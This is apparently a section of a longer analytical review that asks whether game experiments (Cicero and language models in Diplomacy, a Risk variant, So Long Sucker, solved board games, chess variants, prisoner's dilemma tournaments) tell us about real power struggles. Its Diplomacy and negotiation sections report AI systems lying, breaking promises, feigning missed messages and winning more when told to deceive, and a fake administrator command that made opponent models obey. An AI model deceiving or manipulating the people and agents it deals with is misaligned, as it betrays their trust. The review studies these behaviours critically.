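### Tactics or conversation?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They first had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. The messages were ordinary conversation in 60 games, only statements about moves in another 60, and random messages from old human games in the other 60.

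Sending statements about moves, the best kind of message, gained a player an estimated 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more (2.0 to 3.6), so the estimated effect of country was about 14 times that of the kind of message. But these results only cover conversations between copies of Cicero. If those copies seldom change their plans because of a message, even a very persuasive player would gain little from talking to them.

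The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four humans each and let Cicero play the remaining countries. Cicero won 20 of them. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. A comparison by country is more informative. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres and humans with 1.0. As Italy, the averages were 4.1 and 3.9. Each turn lasted only ten minutes, which probably favoured the program, and some of the averages come from very few games.

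To measure persuasion, the researchers asked the humans to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation and took Cicero's plans from its internal records. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient made the suggested move without having planned it beforehand.

| Who made the suggestion | Success with humans | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
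| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Humans were about twice as good as Cicero at changing another human's mind, yet Cicero still won most of the games. This supports the view that Cicero's strength was mainly tactical. But the players knew that a program was taking part and became quite good at spotting it, so they may have rejected some of its proposals out of distrust rather than because its arguments were weak. Cicero also uses other players' messages to predict their moves, and any advantage it gets from this wouldn't show up in a measure of persuasion.

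### Did Cicero deceive people?

Cicero's honesty applied only to what it planned when it sent a message. It recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received another message, so it could make a promise it planned to keep and break it minutes later.

In a 2023 survey of AI deception, Peter Park and colleagues accused Cicero of lying outright. In one example, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised to protect England there, and afterwards told Germany that England believed it. Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, had said that Cicero never intentionally stabbed anyone in the back but sometimes changed its mind. That could be true here if Cicero changed its plan between messages, but England would still have been relying on a promise Cicero no longer meant to keep. Cicero also once explained an absence by mentioning a girlfriend,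 which was false and unrelated to its moves.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes a subtler kind of deception in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. When Cicero planned to betray someone, every honest message would have revealed the plan, so the filters blocked them all and Cicero sent no message. On the next turn, it often apologised for not seeing the other player's message in time. Players often accepted this excuse and kept working with Cicero if they hadn't heard it from Cicero before.

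Wongkamjan and colleagues also counted broken promises about specific moves. These appeared in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, 1.2% of humans' messages to Cicero and 1.5% of humans' messages to each other. These numbers are rough because only about half of the cases that the automatic detector flagged were real, and it couldn't recognise a false promise of a general alliance.

The humans nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. These suspicions were unreliable, since recipients caught only five of the 45 lies that humans admitted telling each other. Humans also lied more often to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it and 2% of those to each other.

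So "largely honest" fairly describes what Cicero said about its current moves, but it is misleading about how Cicero treated its allies. An ally in a real power struggle needs to know whether a promise will still hold later, and whether its partner will warn it if not.

### Language models playing Diplomacy

Cicero needed special training, but general-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy from written instructions. The media company Every launched a project called *AI Diplomacy* in June 2025. It lists 18 models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Seven play at a time, and each can send up to five messages per round of negotiation. According to Every, the most successful models lied and betrayed other players, while Claude often chose peace over victory.

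A tournament like this can't show that the lies caused the wins, because a model that is good at deceiving others may also be better at planning its moves.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13 models in a more controlled set-up. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a much smaller model. No game ran past the game year 1925. The score combined years survived and supply centres held, with a bonus for winning early, so a model could do fairly well without conquering anyone.

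o3 and Kimi-K2 came out on top, and larger models generally did better, although many of the differences were within the margin of error. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is already old. It also describes only how well each model plays one favourable country against one weak opponent.

The researchers then compared o3 and Kimi-K2 in games without negotiation. o3 led by 3.1 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.65 points when the players could negotiate. o3 had unusually good relations with other players for a power of its size, and the researchers suggest that these relations limited its gains because it tended not to take territory from its allies. If they are right, an alliance can limit a strong player's gains even without a betrayal.

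For four of the models, Duffy and colleagues also used GPT-4o to find promises and judge whether the model kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. All four usually kept promises to stay neutral but broke most promises to support another player or join an attack.

Some of this apparent betrayal may be incompetence. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and 6% to 14% of all orders in the main evaluation were invalid, depending on the model. A model that promised support and then wrote an impossible order would therefore appear to have betrayed its ally. The judgements were also only moderately consistent when the researchers repeated them.

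The models' behaviour depended heavily on their instructions. Devstral-Small won three out of ten games as France with the basic instructions and nine out of ten with a version that urged it to attack and told it that holding still never wins. These are small samples, but the change came entirely from the wording, so each result describes the model with a particular set of instructions.

The opponents' habits mattered just as much in an experiment on persuasion. The researchers set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships using a specified method. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy had almost no effect. Lies worked 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey worked 31% of the time. All the recipients were copies of Mistral-Small, another small model. A foreign minister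 would not obey such a command, so its success rate reflects a weakness of Mistral-Small and is very little evidence about diplomacy between people.

### A negotiation study based on Risk

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, compared humans and language models in over 1,100 games of C2C, a variant of Risk rather than Diplomacy. Four players take turns on a map of 12 territories, and dice decide the battles. Each player has a secret objective to conquer two particular regions, and sees only the territories it holds or borders. Players can negotiate in private and send troops to help each other, but agreements are not binding. The first to complete an objective wins.

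The six models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (released in early 2026), GPT-5.2 and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast (late 2025), and GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025). In 82 of the games, one person from a group of 40 students and university staff played against three models. The humans won 41.5% of these games. When models played from the same starting positions, they won 22.0% on average, though the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6%.

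Humans bargained harder than the models. They accepted fewer offers without making a counteroffer, and they promised to send troops in only about 6 out of 100 deals, while the average model made about 38 such promises per 100. Humans kept 65.4% of their agreements and the average model kept 70.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 77.7%, was clearly more reliable than humans. These results are weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that humans were significantly less reliable than the models.

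Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, kept more of its agreements than the average model, but it also sent a deceptive message in more of its negotiations (31.2% compared with 20.2%). A player can mislead others about its aims and still keep its agreements, so honesty and reliability need to be measured separately.

The researchers next changed how one player negotiated and left its three opponents, also language models, as they were. They tested each change from 162 starting positions.

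| Change to one player | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 22.2% |
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% |
| Told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Told to bargain more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

Bargaining harder, the honest alternative, did almost as well as deception, so the rise from 22.2% to 32.7% does not prove that deception wins. The gap between the two was about three games out of 162. Each of the three improvements is also only moderately strong evidence on its own. If the instructions had made no real difference, chance would produce gaps this large between one time in 24 and one time in 59, and testing several instructions made at least one such gap more likely. Even the player told to deceive kept 62.2% of its agreements.

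Nobody tested these instructions against humans, or in a game where all four players followed them. Deception may work well when the other three players are trusting but badly when they expect it.

Removing a C2C player's ability to negotiate cut its wins by nearly half, whereas conversation made hardly any difference in the games between copies of Cicero. One reason is that O'Neill and colleagues designed C2C to make planning easier and negotiation more important. How much diplomacy matters compared with tactics thus depends partly on what a game's designer wants to study, so we cannot infer their relative importance in a war from either experiment.

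### Does betrayal pay?

Betrayal can help a player win, even in games where players cannot talk to each other. In one such game, another Meta program, Diplodocus, invaded Zijlstra's territory and then repeatedly ordered its units to support his. These orders had no tactical use but signalled friendship, so he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

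It is much less clear whether a policy of betrayal helps on average. Zijlstra says players have to lie sparingly in Diplomacy, because each lie makes the victim less likely to trust them later. Cicero did well while seldom lying about its moves, and the humans who played against it in 2024 broke more promises and usually lost. Every's tournament and the C2C player that did better when told to deceive suggest the opposite. These results are compatible if a well-timed betrayal helps a player but a reputation for betrayal hurts them.

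A bad reputation does more harm when players will meet again. An anonymous league hides a player's history, so a victim can usually take revenge only in the same game, and betrayal near the end carries little risk. Governments and firms deal with each other under their own names for years, and third parties hear about what they did. On the other hand, promises in Diplomacy are easier to check than most real ones, since everyone sees the moves at the end of each turn. A government may never learn whether an ally secretly helped its enemy.

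A win rate alone can't show whether keeping or breaking promises helps a player win. In these experiments, win rates depended on tactical skill, the starting country, the instructions, and the habits of the other players, all of which could hide the effect of honesty. A better test would change only a player's honesty and repeat the games against different kinds of opponents. The C2C experiment comes closest, but it used only one kind of opponent.

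Good average results can also hide the risk of a disastrous loss. Diplodocus often played Germany with a strong navy and almost no defence against France. This worked very well overall because most French players didn't attack. Zijlstra suspects that experts would improve their average results by copying it, but dislikes the idea of throwing away a good game. A program can accept an occasional disaster if it wins often enough over many games, but a government can't make up for losing its country by winning later.

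### How close is Diplomacy to a real power struggle?

Although Diplomacy has armies and provinces, Anthony and colleagues call it very abstract, "not unlike Chess or Checkers". They think it unlikely that anyone could reduce a real situation to that level of abstraction. Their programs knew all the rules and saw the whole board between turns, while a real planner would have to cope with uncertainty about both the rules and the current situation.

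The same researchers also give the best reason for using Diplomacy instead of chess, which is that most real problems mix shared and conflicting interests. The player running France has to work out what Italy wants, what Germany has offered, and whether Italy will still need France next year. A real government would ask the same questions.

Diplomacy is useful for studying how alliances work, for instance why people cooperate without enforceable contracts or why silence can be a warning. These mechanisms could also operate in a real power struggle because they depend on the parties' incentives rather than on the game's map. The game gives much less support to claims that a particular program would outmanoeuvre a government, or that deception raises anyone's chances by ten percentage points.

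Even the claims about incentives depend on what counts as success. Only one player can win Diplomacy outright, so every alliance has to end before that happens. Players can also agree on a draw, and some games stop after a fixed number of turns and award points for supply centres, which makes staying loyal and finishing second more attractive. C2C doesn't reward a loyal runner-up in this way. Real allies can both survive a war and share the gains for decades, so the kind of last-turn betrayal that wins a board game could seriously harm a government that still needs allies.

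## How much do results change when an arbitrary rule changes?

Whether betrayal helps a player in Diplomacy depends partly on how the organisers score the game, and they could easily have scored it differently. This leads to a common objection to all experiments with games. Every game has rules that nobody chose for their resemblance to real conflicts, such as the number of pieces or the lines on the board. If changing one of these rules changes who wins, we can learn something about the rule from the win rate, but little about power struggles.

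An experiment measures a contestant's win rate against some set of opponents under one version of the rules. To apply the result to a real power struggle, we need to know either that the struggle resembles that version in the ways that matter, or that the win rate would be about the same under every reasonable version. According to the objection, we usually know neither.

The strongest form of the objection is that nothing carries over from games to power struggles. A weaker form is that a finding carries over only if it still holds when the rules change. This is easier to work with, because researchers can change the rules, play again and see which findings still hold.

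### Nine Men's Morris

Nine Men's Morris is the clearest test case because computers have solved it, so we know the result of perfect play and don't have to estimate it from a sample of games.

After placing their nine men, the players take turns sliding one man to a neighbouring empty point. Three men in a row are called a mill, and a player who forms one removes an enemy man, normally one that isn't in a mill. Under an optional rule, a player with only three men left may "fly", moving a man to any empty point.

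Gasser proved in *Solving Nine Men's Morris* (1996) that the game with flying is a draw. He worked backwards from finished positions. A position is won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. Positions that never get either label are draws. Gasser's computers did this for all 7.7 billion positions that can arise after the placing phase, then searched the 18 placing moves to show that neither player can force a win. His checks found some hardware faults and a programming mistake, which he corrected. Edelkamp, Sulewski and Yücel later confirmed the draw with their own computation in *GPU Exploration of Two-Player Games with Perfect Hash Functions*.

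Players disagree about some of the rules. For example, when one move closes two mills, some let the player remove two men and others only one. Gasser allowed one and thought this choice was unlikely to affect the result, but he did not check.

### Changing the board or the number of men

In *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris*, Gévay and Danner (2014) solved two variants of the game. In Lasker Morris, each player has ten men and can either place a new man or move an old one on every turn. Morabaraba gives each player twelve men and adds lines to the board. Lasker Morris is a draw, like the standard game, but Morabaraba is a win for the first player in 49 moves, counting both sides' moves.

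They also solved all three games for other numbers of men. When both players have the same number, perfect play leads to these results:

| Men per player | Nine Men's Morris | Lasker Morris | Morabaraba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | First player wins | First player wins | First player wins |
| 4 to 6 | Draw | Draw | Draw |
| 7 to 10 | Draw | Draw | First player wins |
| 11 or 12 | Second player wins | Draw | First player wins |

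Nine Men's Morris is a draw. Morabaraba with nine men each differs only in its board, which has extra lines, and the first player wins. Keeping the original board but giving each player three more men makes the game a win for the second player. Someone who used Nine Men's Morris to study whether striking first is an advantage could therefore have concluded that it helps, hurts or makes no difference, depending on choices that have nothing to do with war.

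Gévay and Danner suggest why the second player wins with 11 or 12 men. A player can place a man on any empty point but can only slide one to a neighbouring point, so placing is more powerful. The second player places the last man, and the first player has to reply with a slide. By then the board is nearly full and a player can easily run out of legal moves, which loses the game. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after finding the result, and I doubt many players would have predicted it from the rules.

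Some rules make hardly any difference. Morabaraba players disagree about whether a full board should count as a draw. The board has 24 points, so it can fill up only when both sides have 12 men. Even then, counting it as a draw changes nothing in Morabaraba or Lasker Morris, but on the standard board it turns the second player's win into a draw.

### One extra man beats the first move

The results for unequal armies are much more stable. Gévay and Danner solved every combination from 3 to 12 men a side. Once the larger side has at least seven men, a one-man lead wins in all three games, whoever moves first. For instance, in the standard game a player with nine men beats a player with eight in 35 moves when moving first and 36 when moving second.

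The value of the first move changes completely between these games, but an extra man is worth more than the first move in all of them. This second result counts against the strong form of the objection, that all results depend on arbitrary details, because it holds on a new board, under a new rule about placing and across a wide range of army sizes.

Extra men usually help in Nine Men's Morris, but they can hurt when armies are very small. In the standard game with three men each, the first player wins. If the first player gets a fourth man, the game becomes a draw. The likely reason is flying, an optional rule that lets a player with three men jump anywhere, while a player with four has to slide. Gasser similarly found that a player with three men has a small advantage over a player with four in realistic positions.

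### Two perfect players with different win rates

The solutions describe perfect play, but people don't play perfectly. In Morabaraba, the first player can force a win after only half of the 24 possible first moves. A side with a theoretical win may therefore not win most of its games.

Gévay and Danner tested this with two programs that never make a mistake in Nine Men's Morris. One chose at random among the moves that kept the draw. The other preferred moves that led to difficult positions for the opponent, so it was exploitative in the same way as the Leela odds programs. Both played against people ranked "master" on a games website. The random program won 11 of 47 games (23%), and the exploitative program won 18 of 36 (50%).

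Both programs played by the same rules, and perfect play led to the same result, but the win rate doubled. In Lasker Morris, also a draw under perfect play, the exploitative program won all 16 games in which it moved first, though its opponents were probably weaker because the researchers couldn't find enough strong players of that game. The theoretical result can therefore stay the same while the win rate changes a lot, so anyone asking whether a finding survives a rule change has to specify which of the two they mean.

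### Three chips or seven in So Long Sucker

In Nine Men's Morris, rule changes alter the value of moving first. An experiment from January 2026 suggests they can also change which contestant is best.

So Long Sucker is a game for four players that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players take turns putting coloured chips on piles, and a player whose chip matches the one below captures the pile. A player who runs out of chips has to ask the others for more or drop out. The last player left wins, so every alliance has to end.

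Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B played the game against each other. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, an article on the project's website, reports on 162 games, in which the model that won most often changed with the number of starting chips. When each player started with three chips, GPT-OSS won 67% of games and Gemini 9%. With seven chips, GPT-OSS won 10% and Gemini 90%.

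These headline figures compare two things that changed at once. The three-chip games were silent, while in the seven-chip games the models could send each other messages. A fuller table in Apart Research's *Deception Scales* makes it possible to separate the two changes:

| Model | 3 chips, silent | 7 chips, silent | 3 chips, talking | 7 chips, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 70% | 34.9% | 90% |
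| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 20% | 32.6% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 10% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |

Without conversation, the additional chips still reverse the order of the two leading models. With conversation, Gemini and GPT-OSS are about equal at three chips, and Gemini is far ahead at seven. At three chips, adding conversation alone cuts GPT-OSS's win rate in half and nearly quadruples Gemini's.

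The samples are small. The published tables give only percentages, but these are consistent with 43 games in each mode with three chips, 20 with five and 10 with seven. Those 146 games, plus 16 in which four copies of Gemini played each other, make a total of 162. Gemini's 90% is therefore probably nine wins out of ten, which makes it as uncertain as titotal's win rate at queen odds. Its improvement from three chips to seven is still unlikely to be due to chance in either mode. GPT-OSS's drop from 33% to 10% in the talking games could easily be due to chance.

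The study has other limits. A single author wrote it and published it on the game's website, not in a peer-reviewed journal. It used only one set of instructions, and the earlier experiments with Diplomacy showed how much a model's results can depend on its instructions. The same four models also played in all 146 games, so we don't know whether Gemini would still improve with more chips against stronger models.

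Different models may win short and long games because the games reward different skills. This seems more likely than the author's explanation, though nobody has tested it. The author says that GPT-OSS does well in short games, "where luck matters", and that Gemini's manipulation pays off over time. Length may well matter, since a three-chip game lasts about 17 turns and a seven-chip game about 54. But if luck had decided the short silent games, each model would have won about a quarter of them, and GPT-OSS won 67%. Manipulation through messages can't be the whole explanation either, because Gemini also took the lead in the silent games.

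### Changing the opponents

Changing the opponents affected results even more than changing the rules. A later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports that when the public played against three models at a time, humans won 535 of the 605 games they finished, or 88.4%. Gemini 3 Flash won only 3.7% of these games, compared with 70% of the silent seven-chip games against other models.

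Most people who opened the game never finished it, which could inflate the human win rate if players quit when they were losing. The author counters that nobody had been eliminated in 98% of the unfinished games. This is some evidence against the concern, but a player can be losing long before being eliminated. One reason for the humans' success is that the models mostly attacked each other. When a model eliminated a captured chip, it chose another model's chip 86% of the time, compared with about 67% if it had chosen at random among the other three players.

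Findings about behavior can be as unstable as win rates. *When Agents Lie*, a study in which language models announce a plan before each move, found that the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost all its announced plans in another. Anyone reporting that a model lies 20% of the time therefore needs to say in which game.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, asked whether deception in such studies comes from the models or from the way researchers set up the games. They put agents running on GPT-5.4 into a simulation about gathering resources, with no mention of deception or strategy in the instructions. The agents still deceived each other, so the finding that models can deceive without being prompted to held in the new set-up. They deceived in 28.7% of messages when their goals were aligned and 21.7% when they were competing, which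 contradicts the natural assumption that competition makes them deceive more often, at least when measured per message.

### Nine changes to the rules of chess

In contrast to the examples so far, chess results can hold up when a rule changes. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants, each with one main rule change. AlphaZero then played itself in each version, 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move.

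The table shows the score of White, who moves first, with draws counted as half a point. Castling is a move that takes the king to safety behind its pawns. Stalemate is a position in which a player is not in check but has no legal move, and it normally counts as a draw.

| Rule change | White's score at 1 second | White's score at 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chess) | 51.8% | 50.8% |
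| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| No castling in the first ten moves | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Pawns can only move one square | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| Pawns can always move two squares ("Torpedo") | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Pawns can move two squares from the second or third rank | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| Pawns can move backwards | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| Pawns can move sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% |
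| Players can capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% |

At one minute per move, eight of the nine changes moved White's score by less than one percentage point. The ninth, Torpedo chess, moved it by 3.2 points. White scored at least 50% in every version at both speeds, so moving first never became a disadvantage as it did in Nine Men's Morris. The changes did affect play. When pawns could move sideways, for example, at least one did so in 99.6% of the fast games.

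This is good evidence against the idea that every detail of a game's rules decides who wins. It is weaker evidence that findings about skill hold when the rules change, because the same program played both sides. White's score therefore measures the advantage of moving first between equal players, not whether a stronger player would beat a weaker one equally often in each variant, or whether the best player under one rule would remain the best under another. AlphaZero also had a million training steps on each new variant. A player who had learned only ordinary chess would probably have done much worse against an opponent who had practiced the variant.

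Stronger play also brings the variants' scores closer together. In every variant, longer thinking time led to more draws and moved White's score closer to 50%. If all ten versions are draws under perfect play, as Tomašev and colleagues suspect, two perfect players would score 50% in each. The small differences at one minute per move may partly reflect how close AlphaZero is to perfect play. The rules might matter more among humans, who make more mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues mention that 89% of games had a winner in the first tournament without castling, held in Chennai in January 2020.

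A rule change can also make an individual strategy much stronger or weaker while barely changing the average result. The Chigorin Defence is an opening for Black that experts consider slightly inferior but playable in ordinary chess. When pawns can move sideways, it seems to give White a long-term strategic advantage, and White won every game in a small sample played at one minute per move. AlphaZero avoids the opening in that variant, so White's average score hardly changes. Someone who had studied only how well the Chigorin Defence works, and not how well White does overall, would have concluded that the rule was decisive.

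How robust a finding looks depends on which rules people choose to change. The chess researchers deliberately stayed close to the ordinary game, keeping its board, number of pieces and starting position. In Nine Men's Morris, changing the board and the number of men reversed the results.

### Komi, a rule that sets the win rate

Go has a rule designed to change the win rate. Black has an advantage from moving first, so White receives extra points, called komi, at the end of the game. Komi is now usually 6.5 or 7.5 points, and the half point prevents draws. For most of Go's history, even games had no komi. Tournament organisers raised it over the twentieth century because Black kept winning more than half the time.

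Suppose Black finishes seven points ahead on the board. With a komi of 6.5, Black wins by half a point, and with a komi of 7.5, White wins by half a point. If two players always finished with this margin on the board, raising the komi from 6.5 to 7.5 would change Black's win rate from 100% to 0%.

Results in modern Go are roughly even because people adjusted the komi until they were, so they don't show that moving first gives no advantage. The size of the komi is more informative, since it measures how many points the first move is worth. Similarly, the handicap at which Leela and a grandmaster each score 50% is more informative than the score itself.

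Komi decides games only when the players are close in strength. A professional who beats a beginner by 60 points will win with any normal komi. Objections about arbitrary details therefore matter more in close contests than in very unequal ones. In Nine Men's Morris, too, the results that changed most were those between equal armies.

### Small stakes and large stakes

One rule can make a great difference even when the players are clearly unequal. Mathematicians call the following problem the gambler's ruin. Two players hold N units between them, and each round the loser gives one unit to the winner. They continue until one player has everything. If a player wins each round with probability p and starts with i units, the chance of taking everything is

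(1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

where q = 1 − p is the chance of losing a round.

The formula follows from looking one round ahead. Let f(i) be the chance that a player with i units takes everything. After the next round, the player has either i + 1 or i − 1 units, so f(i) = p·f(i + 1) + q·f(i − 1). Rearranging shows that each additional unit raises the player's chance by q/p times as much as the previous unit did. Adding up these increases with f(0) = 0 and f(N) = 1 gives the formula. If the players are equally good, each unit adds the same amount, so the chance is i/N.

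Suppose the better player wins 55% of rounds but starts with only 20 of the 100 units. At stakes of one unit, i is 20 and N is 100. At stakes of ten units, i is 2 and N is 10, so losing the first two rounds eliminates the player.

| Stake per round | Average number of rounds | Better player's chance | Chance if equally skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 782 | 98% | 20% |
| 2 | 333 | 87% | 20% |
| 5 | 72 | 56% | 20% |
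| 10 | 18 | 38% | 20% |
| 20 | 4 | 29% | 20% |

The better player has the same skill and starting share in every row. Someone who ran the experiment only at stakes of one would conclude that a small advantage in skill overcomes a fourfold disadvantage in resources, but at stakes of ten they would conclude that it usually doesn't.

A weaker player should want higher stakes. A player with 20 units and a 45% chance of winning each round has about one chance in ten million of winning the game at stakes of one, but an 8% chance at stakes of ten and a 13% chance at stakes of 20. The parties in a real conflict may therefore fight over the stakes themselves, which a game with fixed stakes leaves out. The weaker side would look for one decisive battle, and the stronger side would try to avoid it.

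### When a rule stands for something real

The stake determines roughly how many rounds the players get before one of them loses everything, although it looks as arbitrary as the number of men in Nine Men's Morris, since no war has a stake of ten units. Real power struggles also differ in how many rounds they allow. A coup may depend on a few decisions in one night, while two firms competing for a market may make thousands over many years. The two readers who disagreed about intelligence and chaos in the comments on titotal's essay were partly disagreeing about the number of rounds.

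The objection therefore rules out relying on any single win rate, whether 98% or 38%, because nobody knows which stake matches a given power struggle. It does not rule out the finding that the better player's chances rise as the stakes get smaller. Taken literally, the weak form of the objection would throw out too much here. The claim "the better player will probably win" holds at stakes of one but not at stakes of ten, and this dependence on the stakes is the most useful result of the exercise.

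That result also depends on assumptions. The formula treats skill as the only thing that affects a round, so having more units doesn't help a player win the next one. In a war, though, captured factories produce more weapons. Suppose instead that whichever side holds more units wins 55% of rounds, and rounds are even when both hold 50. A player who starts with 20 units has about a 0.1% chance of taking everything if each round is played for one unit, and about a 14% chance if each is played for ten. Smaller stakes mean more rounds, which now help the richer side. A long contest magnifies any advantage that applies in every round, so anyone using this principle first has to find out which advantage that is.

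The number of chips in So Long Sucker may also represent the length of a contest, but the gambler's ruin doesn't fully explain those results. In a two-player gambler's ruin with equal starting shares, the better player is the favourite at every stake, though shorter games bring the chances closer to even. Gemini did worse than average in the short silent games and much better than average in the long ones, so more chips must have changed something besides the number of rounds.

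People can also easily find a real counterpart for a rule after seeing the results. Flying in Nine Men's Morris seems to have nothing to do with war, but someone could compare it to a beaten army that splits into guerrilla bands and can suddenly strike anywhere. The draw between four men and three would then count as a discovery about insurgencies. The comparison would be more convincing if someone had made it before computers solved the game, and had also explained why a side with four men lacks the mobility of a side with three.

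## Do models of repeated conflict and rival states depend on their rules too?

Nobody invented Nine Men's Morris to explain insurgencies. But social scientists and biologists have built other games specifically to explain conflict and cooperation, so we might expect their results to depend less on arbitrary details. The best-known is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do, and usually score these points:

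| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 3, the other gets 3 | You get 0, the other gets 5 |
| **You defect** | You get 5, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

You score more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if they cooperate, 1 instead of 0 if they defect). But if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Two rival states in an arms race are in a similar position if each feels safer with more weapons but both would be better off if neither had to pay for them. In the repeated version, the same two players meet for many rounds, so a player who defects now may suffer for it later.

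### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied this game to submit computer programs that play it. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes the rules. Each of the fourteen programs, plus one that chose at random, played all the others and a copy of itself. Every match lasted exactly 200 rounds, so two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200 each. The winner was the program with the most points overall, no matter how many matches it won.

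The simplest program, tit for tat, came first with an average of 504 points per match. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its opponent did in the previous round. The runner-up averaged 500 points, and the random program came last with 276. Axelrod published an analysis and held a second tournament with 63 programs, which tit for tat also won. The length of a match in the second tournament depended partly on chance, so entrants couldn't design their programs around a known last round.

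Axelrod thought tit for tat succeeded because it was nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving and easy to understand. Social scientists have since recommended it in hundreds of publications for use in real disputes. However, tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, since it only defects after the opponent has. It won because both players tended to score well in its matches.

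### Changing one entrant or the format

Rapoport and colleagues list the score of every match in the first tournament, so we can work out what would have happened with different entrants. Tit for tat finished with 7,568 points and the runner-up with 7,507. Against one program, Graaskamp, tit for tat scored 597 points and the runner-up 310. Without Graaskamp, the runner-up would have won by 7,197 points to 6,971. Axelrod called Graaskamp and another program, Downing, "kingmakers", because the order of the top eight depended largely on how those programs did against these two.

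Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format by dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit for tat won only 11.0% of the tournaments across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. The original runner-up won 30.0%, and the program that had come sixth won 24.8%.

This change is smaller than it seems. The top eight programs in the original tournament were all nice, and together they won 99.7% of the new tournaments. When only those eight play each other, tit for tat ties for last place, but less than two points per match behind the winner. When two of them score differently in a match, the gap is usually five points, such as 600 to 595. A program would beat tit for tat by five points if it cooperated for 198 rounds and then defected twice. So the format affects whether tit for tat is the best program, but not the broader finding that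 nice programs did well against these opponents.

### Points or victories?

Axelrod ranked programs by total points. If he had counted wins instead, as most sports do, tit for tat would have come last with none. The program with the most wins was 11th on points, and the two rankings were practically unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, those that won more matches tended to rank lower on points (a correlation of −0.45).

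Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in a larger study, *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. They ran a tournament between 176 strategies 50,000 times. A strategy that always defects typically beat 162 of its 175 opponents, but none of the 15 strategies with the most wins was among the 15 with the most points. The top scorers took advantage of weak strategies but never defected first against other strong ones.

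Whether the total score or who finishes ahead matters more depends on the situation. A trading company with many partners can get rich even if each partner gains slightly more than it does from their deal. Two claimants to the same throne care only about which of them ends up ahead. Power struggles are often more like the fight for the throne, so tit for tat's high total is weaker evidence about them than its reputation suggests.

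The payoffs also matter. Any four payoffs ranked in the same order make a prisoner's dilemma, as long as two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Rapoport and colleagues mention a 1965 study in which cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4% across seven versions of the game with different payoffs. Cooperation was lowest when players earned one point for mutual cooperation but lost 50 if betrayed. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that tit for tat might not win a tournament with payoffs like these, though they did not run one. In simulations by Kretz, different strategies won under different payoffs.

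### Tit for tat against hundreds of strategies

Tit for tat won none of the 50,000 tournaments that Harper and colleagues ran. The top 11 strategies were all trained with machine learning. They had an advantage because they had trained against many of the opponents they met in the tournaments.

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper drew a random set of 3 to 195 strategies for each tournament in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), to avoid relying on one set of entrants. They ran about 11,400 tournaments of each of four types, with or without random errors and with a fixed or random length. No strategy did well in all of them. An earlier version of this work, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), found that tit for tat typically finished about a third of the way down the table in standard tournaments.

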